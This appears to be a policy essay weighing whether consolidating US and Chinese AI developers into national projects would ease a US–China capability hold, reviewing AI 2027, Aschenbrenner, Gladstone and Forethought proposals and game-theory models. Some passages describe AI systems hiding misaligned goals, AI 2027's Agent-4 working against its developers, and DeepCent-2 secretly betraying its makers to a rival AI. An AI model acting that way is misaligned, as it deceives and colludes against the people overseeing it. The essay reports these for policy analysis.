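# Merging AI Developers into Two National Projects to Make a US–China Deal Possible

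## The argument for merging AI developers into two national projects

A few companies in the United States, and many more in China, build the most capable AI systems. Some researchers who fear losing control of such systems want all of these companies to pause at an agreed level of capability. One argument is that this would be easier if each country first merged its leading developers into a single national project, since two parties may be able to make and keep a deal that a dozen or more could not. The scenario *AI 2027* and several policy proposals include such a merger.

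A frontier developer is an organisation that can train AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as the best in the world. Consolidation means bringing a country's frontier developers, or their computing power and staff, under one organisation. A national project is the resulting organisation, which the state owns or directs. In a two-party deal, only the US and Chinese governments negotiate, and only they are responsible for compliance.

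A US–China deal on AI may be a long way off. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, called a grand bargain between the two countries "neither realistic nor desirable", though it also noted that China has begun to invest more in AI safety. The argument for merging can hold even if a deal is unlikely, because it claims only that merging would make a deal more likely than it is now.

### What a capability hold is for

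A capability hold is an agreement to keep the most capable AI at a chosen level for as long as safety research needs. At that level, AI has to be capable enough to be of real help with the research, but not so capable that it might escape human control. Most of the research is on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend, and the plan is for the AI systems themselves to do much of this work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) puts the crucial time for a pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

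Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, gave several reasons why developers might need years to build superintelligence safely in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One is that the worst failures may stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and conceal those goals until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot simply test the system, see the error and fix it. Another is that several changes of method probably lie between present AI and superintelligence, each with its own training runs, and developers may have to stop and restart more than once. Safety measures also take money and time, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car.

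Kokotajlo thinks that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and that human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade. The hope is to first build trustworthy human-level AI researchers, because a billion of them, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might plausibly finish in a few years. These are one forecaster's judgements, and nobody yet has a good way to measure how long alignment will take. A premise of the argument for merging is that a hold is worth having.

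A hold is also more fragile than many agreements, because a single developer can defeat it. Cutting carbon emissions brings the world most of the benefit even if one country in ten refuses. But a developer that carries on after the others stop can use its AI to build better AI, pass the agreed level and reach superintelligence before the safety research is finished, and everybody bears the result. The others know this, so even a suspicion of defection (breaking the agreement, openly or in secret) gives them a reason to start again.

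A hold is therefore less likely to last when more developers have to keep to it. Suppose ten developers join a hold and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping to it. The chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For two equally reliable parties, it is about 90%. These figures are invented, and real developers do not act independently, but this is the intuition behind the proposal.

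### Who would have to stop, and how far apart they are

The American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Gul (2026) wrote in late November in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. xAI also exists mainly to build models, and Meta, Amazon and Nvidia train their own. The three leaders score close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one scale. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had shared first place, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was just behind them at 166.

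China's list is longer and messier. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax also maintain model families. Some developers come from other industries. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul sees the number of developers as a national strength, because China would remain at the frontier even if one or two failed. But anyone trying to arrange a hold would have to bind dozens of organisations.

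Estimates of how far China trails the US differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that US developers built every model at the frontier of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025, with Chinese models seven months behind on average, four at the closest and fourteen at the widest. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and in which China is strong, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% performance gap between the two countries' top models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Unlike the other estimates, this figure compares scores rather than dates, and when scores climb quickly a gap of a few per cent can still take months to close.

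In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cast doubt on older estimates of how far China trails the United States. It finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in the text ranking of the comparison site Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, and that the new model suggested this lead might have gone. The headline overstated the evidence, because the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing bodies, found the model significantly below the newest frontier systems at hacking tasks. By the autumn, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed six to seven months behind the best closed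 models. Together, these findings suggest that China is four to eight months behind, and closer on general text than on cyber skills.

These figures measure the gap, the time since American models were as capable as Chinese ones are now. A bargain depends instead on the lead, the time the second-placed country would need to reach the first-placed country's present capability. The lead and the gap will differ if the follower speeds up or slows down. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, about 72% of the world's AI compute (the specialised chips, and the calculation they perform) has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The United States tightened its chip controls again in November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its major releases to come twelve or more months apart,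 rather than six, if it loses all its overseas computing access. The lead may therefore be longer than the gap.

The US lead is still probably shorter than the time the research would take. If the United States stopped alone for several years, Chinese developers would have time to catch up and pass it, although Kokotajlo thinks a US slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. A long pause would also require the agreement to cover more developers, because a company seven months behind at the start could exceed the limit within a year or two if it weren't bound too.

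### Four arrangements that people call consolidation

The word covers arrangements that differ in who decides what gets trained, and not all of them turn many parties into one.

A merger into one company would put the developers under a single management, with private shareholders as owners. The government would still have to control that company before it could answer for its conduct to other countries, and a company with no domestic competitor may be hard to control. By the definition above, the company would become a national project only once the state directed it.

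State ownership means that the government buys or seizes the developers. This gives the government final authority over them, but by itself it does not reduce the number of developers. A state could own five laboratories and let them compete with one another. State ownership turns many parties into one when the government also puts the laboratories under a single chain of command.

In a state-directed consortium, the companies keep their own shareholders and products but pool chips and researchers in a joint programme that the government steers. This leaves one frontier developer only if the members give up frontier training of their own; otherwise, the consortium becomes an additional developer competing alongside them.

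Under licensing, private companies keep training separately, but each needs the state's permission to go beyond a certain point. The number of developers stays the same, so licensing is not consolidation in the sense used here. It could still produce a two-party deal if each government can enforce its licences well enough to promise the other that every company will stop. Neither government is currently set up to do that. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and the evaluation process begun by the June 2026 executive order remains voluntary. China has a similar problem, with responsibility spread across many regulators, ministries and security bodies.

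As licensing shows, the number of organisations that can train frontier AI is separate from the number of parties that sign and answer for the agreement. Merging developers reduces the number of organisations, in the hope that the number of parties will fall to two.

### The six premises

The argument's conclusion is that the United States and China are more likely to reach and keep a capability hold if each first merges its frontier developers into a national project than if the developers stay separate. The argument has six premises.

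1. Fewer parties make a hold easier to agree and to keep. Each developer is one more that must consent and one more that might cheat. Companies that have merged also no longer need to outrun each other, although Forethought points out that some racing between teams could survive inside a single project.

2. The two governments can answer for every developer that matters. This has to be true of companies at home that a merger misses and of developers in third countries, and it has to stay true for as long as the hold lasts.

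3. Merging does not convince the rival that a race has begun. A government that wanted to stop might gather its chips and researchers in one place, and so might a government that wanted to sprint. Forethought raises the possibility that a Western merger would prompt China to centralise and speed up as well.

4. Merging does not make the merging country less willing to stop. If a government justifies the project to its public as the way to beat the other side, a pause at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a longer lead in hand.

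5. Merging does not provoke sabotage or attack before a deal exists. The merger comes first and the deal afterwards, so for some period the rival faces a stronger opponent with no agreement to restrain it. A blockade of Taiwan, the centre of advanced chipmaking, is Forethought's example of how China might respond.

6. No cheaper route leads to the same two-party deal. Regulation might temper the race among separate companies, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, the newer scenario from Kokotajlo's team, has each country regulate its own companies under a US–China agreement.

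The argument needs all six premises. If having fewer developers doesn't help, there is no reason to merge them. If important developers are beyond the reach of both governments, the hold could fail even if Washington and Beijing keep their word. A merger that starts a race, hardens the position of the government that carried it out or provokes an attack could destroy the deal it was meant to make possible. And if licences would work just as well, the two countries would be taking on the burden and danger of merging unnecessarily.

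Some of the premises conflict, and the earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much. Ten separate companies, each with a 95% chance of keeping the hold, had about a 60% chance of all keeping it. If each national project keeps it with probability *q*, both do with probability *q*², so merging improves the odds only if *q* is above roughly 77%. A national project could therefore be noticeably less reliable than an ordinary company and the merger would still help, but *q* might well fall below 77% if a government had come to see the project as its means of winning.

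The conclusion is only about the chances of a hold, so someone could accept every premise and still oppose merging because of its domestic effects. Forethought tentatively thinks that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because a single project so close to the government would concentrate power and make a coup easier.

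## Proposals to merge developers first and bargain with China afterwards

A scenario, a manifesto, a security investigation and a draft treaty, published between June 2024 and January 2026, describe how the United States might merge its leading AI developers before reaching any agreement with China. All four advocate or predict an American lead. The timing and terms of any offer to China help show whether the merger also serves a capability hold.

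### A treaty that arrives after superintelligence

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is a month-by-month story with two endings. In the hopeful one, the "slowdown", the United States merges its developers and later signs a treaty with China. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, and the leading Chinese company is DeepCent.

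China merges its AI developers first. In mid-2026 its leader, worried about the race and short of chips, starts to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share what they know, and over the next year the best researchers move into a collective led by DeepCent. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute early on, and more than 80% of new chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 DeepCent can use nearly all the country's compute.

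The American government waits more than a year longer. When officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, the president's advisers from the tech industry warn that doing so would destroy what makes the company valuable. By August, AI systems dominate OpenBrain's research, and the White House draws up a contingency plan in case the American lead comes under threat. The government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent would have 10%.

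That same August, China already wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail because American officials would rather extend their lead than sign a treaty. The number of American companies does not seem to be the obstacle, since OpenBrain is well ahead of the others and works closely with the president.

The two endings diverge in October. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*. The government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent, which was two months behind,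 catches up.

The merger follows in November, to protect the lead. The president bargains with the heads of the other American companies, who accept a soft form of nationalisation in return for concessions, including a place in the project. He then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the five biggest trailing efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability in all areas, and to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, as planned. American companies together held 70% in August, so the other American owners keep about a fifth of the world's compute. An enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, supervises the project. *AI 2027*'s own summary describes the merger as a way to give OpenBrain more resources and doesn't mention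 making a deal easier.

In the story, the conditions that merging is meant to create are in place by December 2027. Each government has a national project, the two projects are about equally capable, and both countries have been working on ways to verify a deal. Inspectors could confirm that the chips are switched off, which is reliable but leaves an enormous amount of compute unused. Alternatively, each side could register its best chips and fit them with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are computing, while the other side helps design the devices and supervises their installation. Each government would assume that the other had hidden a few data centres, but a hidden cluster with 5% of the compute used before the deal could do research at only about 5% of the previous speed.

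China wants a mutual slowdown badly enough to consider going to war for it, but the talks produce nothing because neither government wants to look as if it has given in, and neither is convinced that the devices would stop the other from cheating. The United States tightens its export controls instead. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI presents three options, including a compromise with China, and the president chooses to try to win outright.

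Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, five months after the merger, and the treaty follows in July. By then AI systems are steering the talks on both sides. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, does not share its makers' goals, and it secretly betrays them to its American counterpart in return for a share of the resources in space. In the public treaty, both countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty. They replace the chips at the same pace so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. The treaty does not limit AI capability, which keeps improving afterwards.

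The slowdown ending therefore has no hold on capabilities, and its treaty comes three months too late to serve as one. Within the story, someone who favours merging can fairly argue that even this bargain has only two parties, and that the American merger made China keener on a slowdown by leaving it with a fifth of its rival's compute. But the same advantage in compute gave the American president a reason to hold out for victory, and the talks that could have led to a hold failed when both countries already had national projects. The merger does give the US some time for safety research without China's consent, because OpenBrain, with five times DeepCent's compute, can work with a weaker and more transparent AI and still pull ahead.

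A story is weak evidence of how real governments would act. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offer *AI 2027* as a prediction and say they don't endorse many of the choices in it. Still, this ending was their best guess at how people might muddle through and stay in control, and it includes a merger but no deal with China before superintelligence.

### Winning first and offering terms afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had brought the idea of a merged government project to a wide audience a year earlier with the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This was mainly a forecast, though he also argued that the alternatives were worse.

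Aschenbrenner didn't expect outright nationalisation. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government, and might work with the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would be in command, because he thought it reckless to leave private chief executives in charge of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

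Most of his reasons concern theft, command and the race with China, but one is close to the argument for merging. Competing laboratories might rush through the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. If the United States wanted to use some of its lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months, the Western laboratories would have to act together, which they could do inside a single project without negotiating with one another. This would deal with the domestic race, but Situational Awareness still relies on staying ahead of China, and the lead may be thin. If China is four to eight months behind, as recent estimates suggest, a three-month delay would use up between three-eighths and three-quarters of that lead.

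Aschenbrenner's terms for China also depend on that lead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter, he argued that only a healthy lead for the democracies would leave enough margin for error. He also argued that American leadership was the only realistic route to a nonproliferation regime, meaning rules to keep dangerous uses of superintelligence from spreading. He proposed offering China a deal once it was clear the United States would win, because Chinese leaders would then have little choice but to negotiate. China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

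Aschenbrenner's plan is a poor fit for a capability hold because China would get its offer only when the contest was nearly over. Until then, the plan gives Chinese leaders no reason to slow down. They would watch a merged American project move towards what he describes as a decisive military advantage, with a promise of fair treatment to come later from the winner.

The essay's political predictions have not come true so far. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But developers had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national AI project. Dubach treats the verdict as provisional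 because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

Others used the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, mainly because it suggested victory. In 2024, a congressional commission called for a programme of that kind. The think tank SCSP recommended "moonshot" programmes on the same model in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. The memorandum's subject line described the contents as ideas to ensure that America wins.

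### A project built for security and delay

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the most detailed study of how an American project might work, treats a deal with China as out of reach for now. Harris and Harris spent a year on the study for the company Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. In their plan, the project's overriding objective is a substantial lead over China and every other adversary.

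Harris and Harris want the United States first to actively delay China's progress and secure its own laboratories against theft, and only then to push towards superintelligence. They argue that without security the United States has no lead, because Chinese spies can take whatever its laboratories produce. The published version of their plan blacks out much of how the delaying would work, but they say openly that they want offensive operations from the first day.

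Harris and Harris are less definite about merging. They say they don't want to dwell on the project's exact form, and they settle on a public–private partnership with the frontier laboratories. They mention a merger in a footnote, where they suggest dividing revenue among the laboratories according to their market value when they merge. They name no law that would compel anyone to join. Investors would keep paying because they would receive returns from any models the project could safely sell, and perhaps favourable tax treatment. The government would pay for security, safety research and oversight. It could hardly pay for everything, since the large cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending.

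The Department of Energy would probably supervise the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear nonproliferation. Most of the specialists doubted that a government department could run frontier AI research from day to day, so the companies would do that. Harris and Harris take the nuclear chain of command as their model for the gravest decisions, which more than one person would have to approve.

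The proposal includes no offer to China. Harris and Harris write that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. These conversations are useful evidence of opinion in one part of Washington, but the professions they list do not include diplomats, and people who work on attack and defence may be quicker than most to rule out a bargain.

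They allow for a later agreement with China, which the project could support by helping to develop tamper-proof monitoring and remote shutdown for chips, so that the agreement would not depend on trust. In April 2025 they thought such devices were years away, though advanced AI might speed up the work. The devices would help a future deal, but developing them doesn't require a merger. A government could start funding verification research at once while the companies stayed separate.

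Harris and Harris also write that, with much better intelligence about Chinese progress, the United States might gain the option of not building superintelligence at all if it seemed uncontrollable. This would not depend on a promise from Beijing, but American leaders would have to know that China was not close to building it, and would probably have to use sabotage to keep it that way.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also supports the security case for government involvement. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI. If the two governments froze their best AI at an agreed level, a thief who copied it could continue developing it. Better security could therefore help a hold last, even where advocates of security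 want it for the sake of winning. But the government could also impose and support better security at each company separately, so this is only a partial argument for merging.

### A monopoly with a place for China

Of the four texts, only Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes an offer to China from the start. It describes a treaty organisation modelled on Intelsat, an international body set up under US leadership to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries that chipmaking depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

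The treaty merges the right to train frontier AI. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, initially defined as using more than 10^27 computing operations to train a single model. A member could exceed that limit only with the project's approval and under supervision to confirm that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. The companies would survive, and the project would hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

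The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members and companies. Votes would follow ownership, except that companies would get none. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

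China could buy a stake as a later member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. It could instead stay outside and remain in good standing by verifiably not training above the limit without permission and by not attacking members. In return, it would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a small share of the ownership. If China did neither, members would cut it off from all trade related to AI.

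In one sense this is the bargain that supporters of merging hope for, because China would stop frontier training in exchange for something. But the terms are lopsided. Half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing is divided equally among them and half by population, so if every country qualified, China's free share would be a little under 1%. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so they could outvote China on everything. A country only months behind the frontier might well prefer to continue frontier training, unless it expected to lose or valued the promise about its sovereignty very highly.

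The safeguards are also meant mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI has been built. Half of the project's data centres would be on American soil and half with other founders, whose leaders would all have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would take two-thirds of the group. These measures would do little to reassure China, which would have no kill switch and no part of the weights. The draft treaty also does not explain how anyone would verify that a country outside the project was keeping to the limit. Forethought concedes in the notes to *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the proposal, that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

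The project would eventually build superintelligence rather than stop at a chosen level, but its monopoly would give it room to slow down on the way. Forethought thinks that pauses of only a few months each could do a great deal of good, and would accept AGI arriving sooner in return for a developer that can stop and start. A pause is most valuable once AI systems can do research themselves, because far more safety work then gets done each month. Kokotajlo would probably consider a few months too short.

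Forethought published the proposal as work in progress, and its author had grown more hesitant about it since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seemed more likely to solve alignment. Forethought also lists a drawback that bears directly on a hold. The project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, which could lead to racing or conflict.

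### What each author claims for merging

| Text | What merges, and by what means | Who runs it | Offer to China, and when | How compliance is checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Compute of five trailing US companies; Defense Production Act | Committee of executives and officials | A treaty, three months after superintelligence | Chips that run only a treaty-enforcing AI | Lead |
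| Situational Awareness | US laboratories and cloud companies; contracts or a joint venture | US government | Non-interference and shared benefits, once the US is clearly winning | American enforcement | Lead |
| Harris and Harris | Work of the frontier laboratories; partnership, possibly a merger | Companies, under the Department of Energy | None for now | Monitoring devices on chips, still to be developed | Lead |
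| Forethought | Frontier training in all member countries; treaty | Board with a US majority | Minor membership, or benefits for not training, from the start | No inspection method given; loss of AI trade as the penalty | Lead, with room to pause |

None of these authors claims that two national projects could agree on a hold more easily than many companies could. Aschenbrenner and Forethought expect merging to help get China to accept a deal, but in both accounts China accepts because it is behind and has poor alternatives. Kokotajlo's team has the United States merge its developers to gain resources, and Harris and Harris want a national project for security and a longer lead.

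## Whether a race between two is easier to stop than a race among many

Support for premise 1, that a hold is easier with fewer parties, has to come from outside these proposals. Economists and political scientists have long studied how the number of parties affects cooperation, usually on price-fixing, trade or weapons. Most of this work indicates that cooperation is easier among fewer parties, but one branch suggests that it may be hardest between two.

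### More teams usually make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

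A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is low, the teams are close in skill and any of them can get ahead by cutting corners, but when it is high, the most capable team will usually win anyway.

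Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the level of safety at which no team could do better by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The calculation is simplest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety from s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But with n teams it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

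s = μ / (e × n)

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. In a crowded race, a team's own precautions are less likely to be the ones that matter, so it has less reason to take them. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

The results change with what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and for one in which everybody's capability is public. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

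| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer in only one of these situations, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. At that point the chance of disaster with two teams is only about 5%, so extra teams help only when the race is already fairly safe. Nobody knows what value of μ would describe AI development today.

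The race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. This is a problem for a capability hold, because each side would learn through verification how advanced the other is, and if the hold broke down, the race would resume with better-informed competitors. But better information doesn't always make the race more dangerous. With two teams, making private knowledge public raises the chance of disaster from 3% to 10% when μ is 5, and lowers it from 56% to 42% when μ is 1.

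Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and they suggest joint projects as a way to reduce enmity. Two rival national projects would reduce the number of teams but might well increase the enmity, and in the formula above only the product of the two matters. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 choose the same level of safety as two teams with an enmity of 1. If American companies would mind losing to one another much less than Washington would mind losing to Beijing, the greater enmity after a merger could cancel much of the safety gained from having fewer teams. The comparison is rough because every pair of teams in the model has the same enmity, while American companies already compete with Chinese ones as well as with each other.

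A larger limitation is that no team in this model can stop racing. The teams choose how careful to be, and one of them always builds the AI. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams on better terms could agree to be more careful than they would be in equilibrium, but they don't model how the teams would keep such an agreement.

### When keeping a hold is worth more than breaking it

Economists have a standard way to analyse agreements that no court will enforce. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, uses it to examine when rival firms can keep prices high without a formal cartel. The firms do best over time if they all keep prices high, but any one can take the whole market for a while by undercutting the rest. A hold creates a similar temptation.

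Suppose n developers keep a hold and share a prize worth V in every period, so that each receives V/n. The prize might include a safer world and the profits from AI that the agreement allows. A defector takes all of V for one period. The others then find out, cooperation ends for good, and nobody receives anything more. Each developer has a discount factor, δ, which is the weight it gives to a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. A developer that is impatient, or that expects the hold to collapse soon anyway, has a low δ.

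Keeping the hold is worth

V/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = V / (n(1 − δ))

while defecting is worth V. Keeping the hold is therefore at least as good as defecting only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two parties, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. This means two parties could maintain a hold at any interest rate up to 100% per period, three at up to 50% and eight at up to about 14%. An extra party makes defection more tempting because it reduces each member's share of the prize and lets a defector take more from the others.

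Full compliance is also more likely in a small group. If each party is 95% reliable, as assumed earlier, all the parties comply about 90% of the time in a group of two and about 66% of the time in a group of eight. A small group also has fewer pairs to monitor. If every party has to monitor every other, two parties make one pair and eight make 28. Counting pairs probably exaggerates the benefit of merging, because a shared inspectorate would have to watch eight developers, not 28 pairs, and a national project with eight data centres has as many sites to inspect as eight companies with one each.

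The threshold also assumes equal shares. When two firms divide the market unequally, as Ivaldi and colleagues show, the smaller one is harder to keep in the agreement, because it needs a discount factor of at least one minus its share. Suppose the United States and China divided the benefits of a hold in proportion to the AI compute that has gone to each since 2022, about 72% and 10% of the world total. China would receive 12% of the benefits and would need a discount factor of about 0.88, slightly higher than each of eight equal parties would need. This is a pessimistic case, because China would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe however few chips it had. But a very unequal division could cancel the advantage of having only two parties.

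The length of a period also matters, because in practice it is the time a defector has before the others discover the breach and respond. If discovery takes a year, eight equal parties each need a discount factor of at least 0.875 a year. If it takes a month, they need 0.875 a month, or about 0.2 a year. Two parties that took a year to discover a breach would need 0.5 a year, so on this measure it would be easier to keep eight developers in an agreement under good inspection than two national projects under poor inspection. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon likewise found that agreements between states are easier to enforce when the parties can detect cheating and respond quickly.

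The threat of punishment must also be believable, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that this requires the other parties to still want to retaliate after a defection. Firms that retaliate with a price war lose some profit, but retaliating after a failed hold means restarting a race that the parties stopped because it might end in catastrophe. A developer might bet that the others would rather tolerate some cheating. Newcomers can also weaken an agreement, since members lose less by breaking it if outsiders are about to spoil it anyway.

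The analysis so far depends on the other parties being able to punish a defector later, but the first developer to build superintelligence might win permanently. If it took V in every period from then on, defecting would be worth V/(1 − δ), which is n times as much as keeping the hold. Even perfectly patient parties would then defect, whether there were two of them or eight. Fearon describes a similar problem with agreements to share power after a civil war, because a faction that gains control of the state can eliminate or permanently weaken its opponents with a single defection.

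A developer might still keep the hold if it thought an attempt to break out would probably fail. Suppose a defector wins permanently with probability p, and otherwise gets nothing because the others stop it in time or because it loses control of its own AI. Defecting is then worth pV/(1 − δ), and keeping the hold is at least as good if p is no higher than 1/n. Two equal parties would keep the hold if a breakout had up to a 50% chance of success, while eight would do so only up to 12.5%. Having fewer parties therefore helps even in this harsh case, provided p stays the same. But p might rise, because a national project with most of its country's compute would have a better chance of winning than any of the companies that went into it.

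### Two firms and four in the laboratory

People don't always behave as these equations predict, so economists have also tested the effect of the number of competitors in laboratory markets. Participants act as firms selling the same product and choose how much to produce in each round. The price falls as total output rises. Together the firms would earn the most by producing little, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back.

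If demand follows a straight line and each unit costs the same to make, the firms earn most as a group when they produce half as much as they would under perfect competition. In the Cournot equilibrium, where each firm maximises its own profit given what the others produce, total output is two-thirds of the competitive level with two firms, three-quarters with three, four-fifths with four and five-sixths with five. Total output below the Cournot level is a sign that the firms are cooperating.

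Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran experimental markets with two, three, four and five firms under a common design and compared the results with earlier experiments. They found some collusion with two firms, while markets with three tended to produce about the equilibrium amount. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and usually produced at least the equilibrium amount, and some came close to perfect competition.

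Others have found much the same. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several studies, beginning with one from 1963 in which pairs of firms colluded slightly more than groups of three. In a 2018 experiment, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and again from four to two. But another team, which compared two firms with three and used managers as participants, found no statistically significant effect.

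More time doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. Earlier researchers found that markets that looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly became more collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and found the same change with two firms, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive. Average output with four firms always stayed above the equilibrium.

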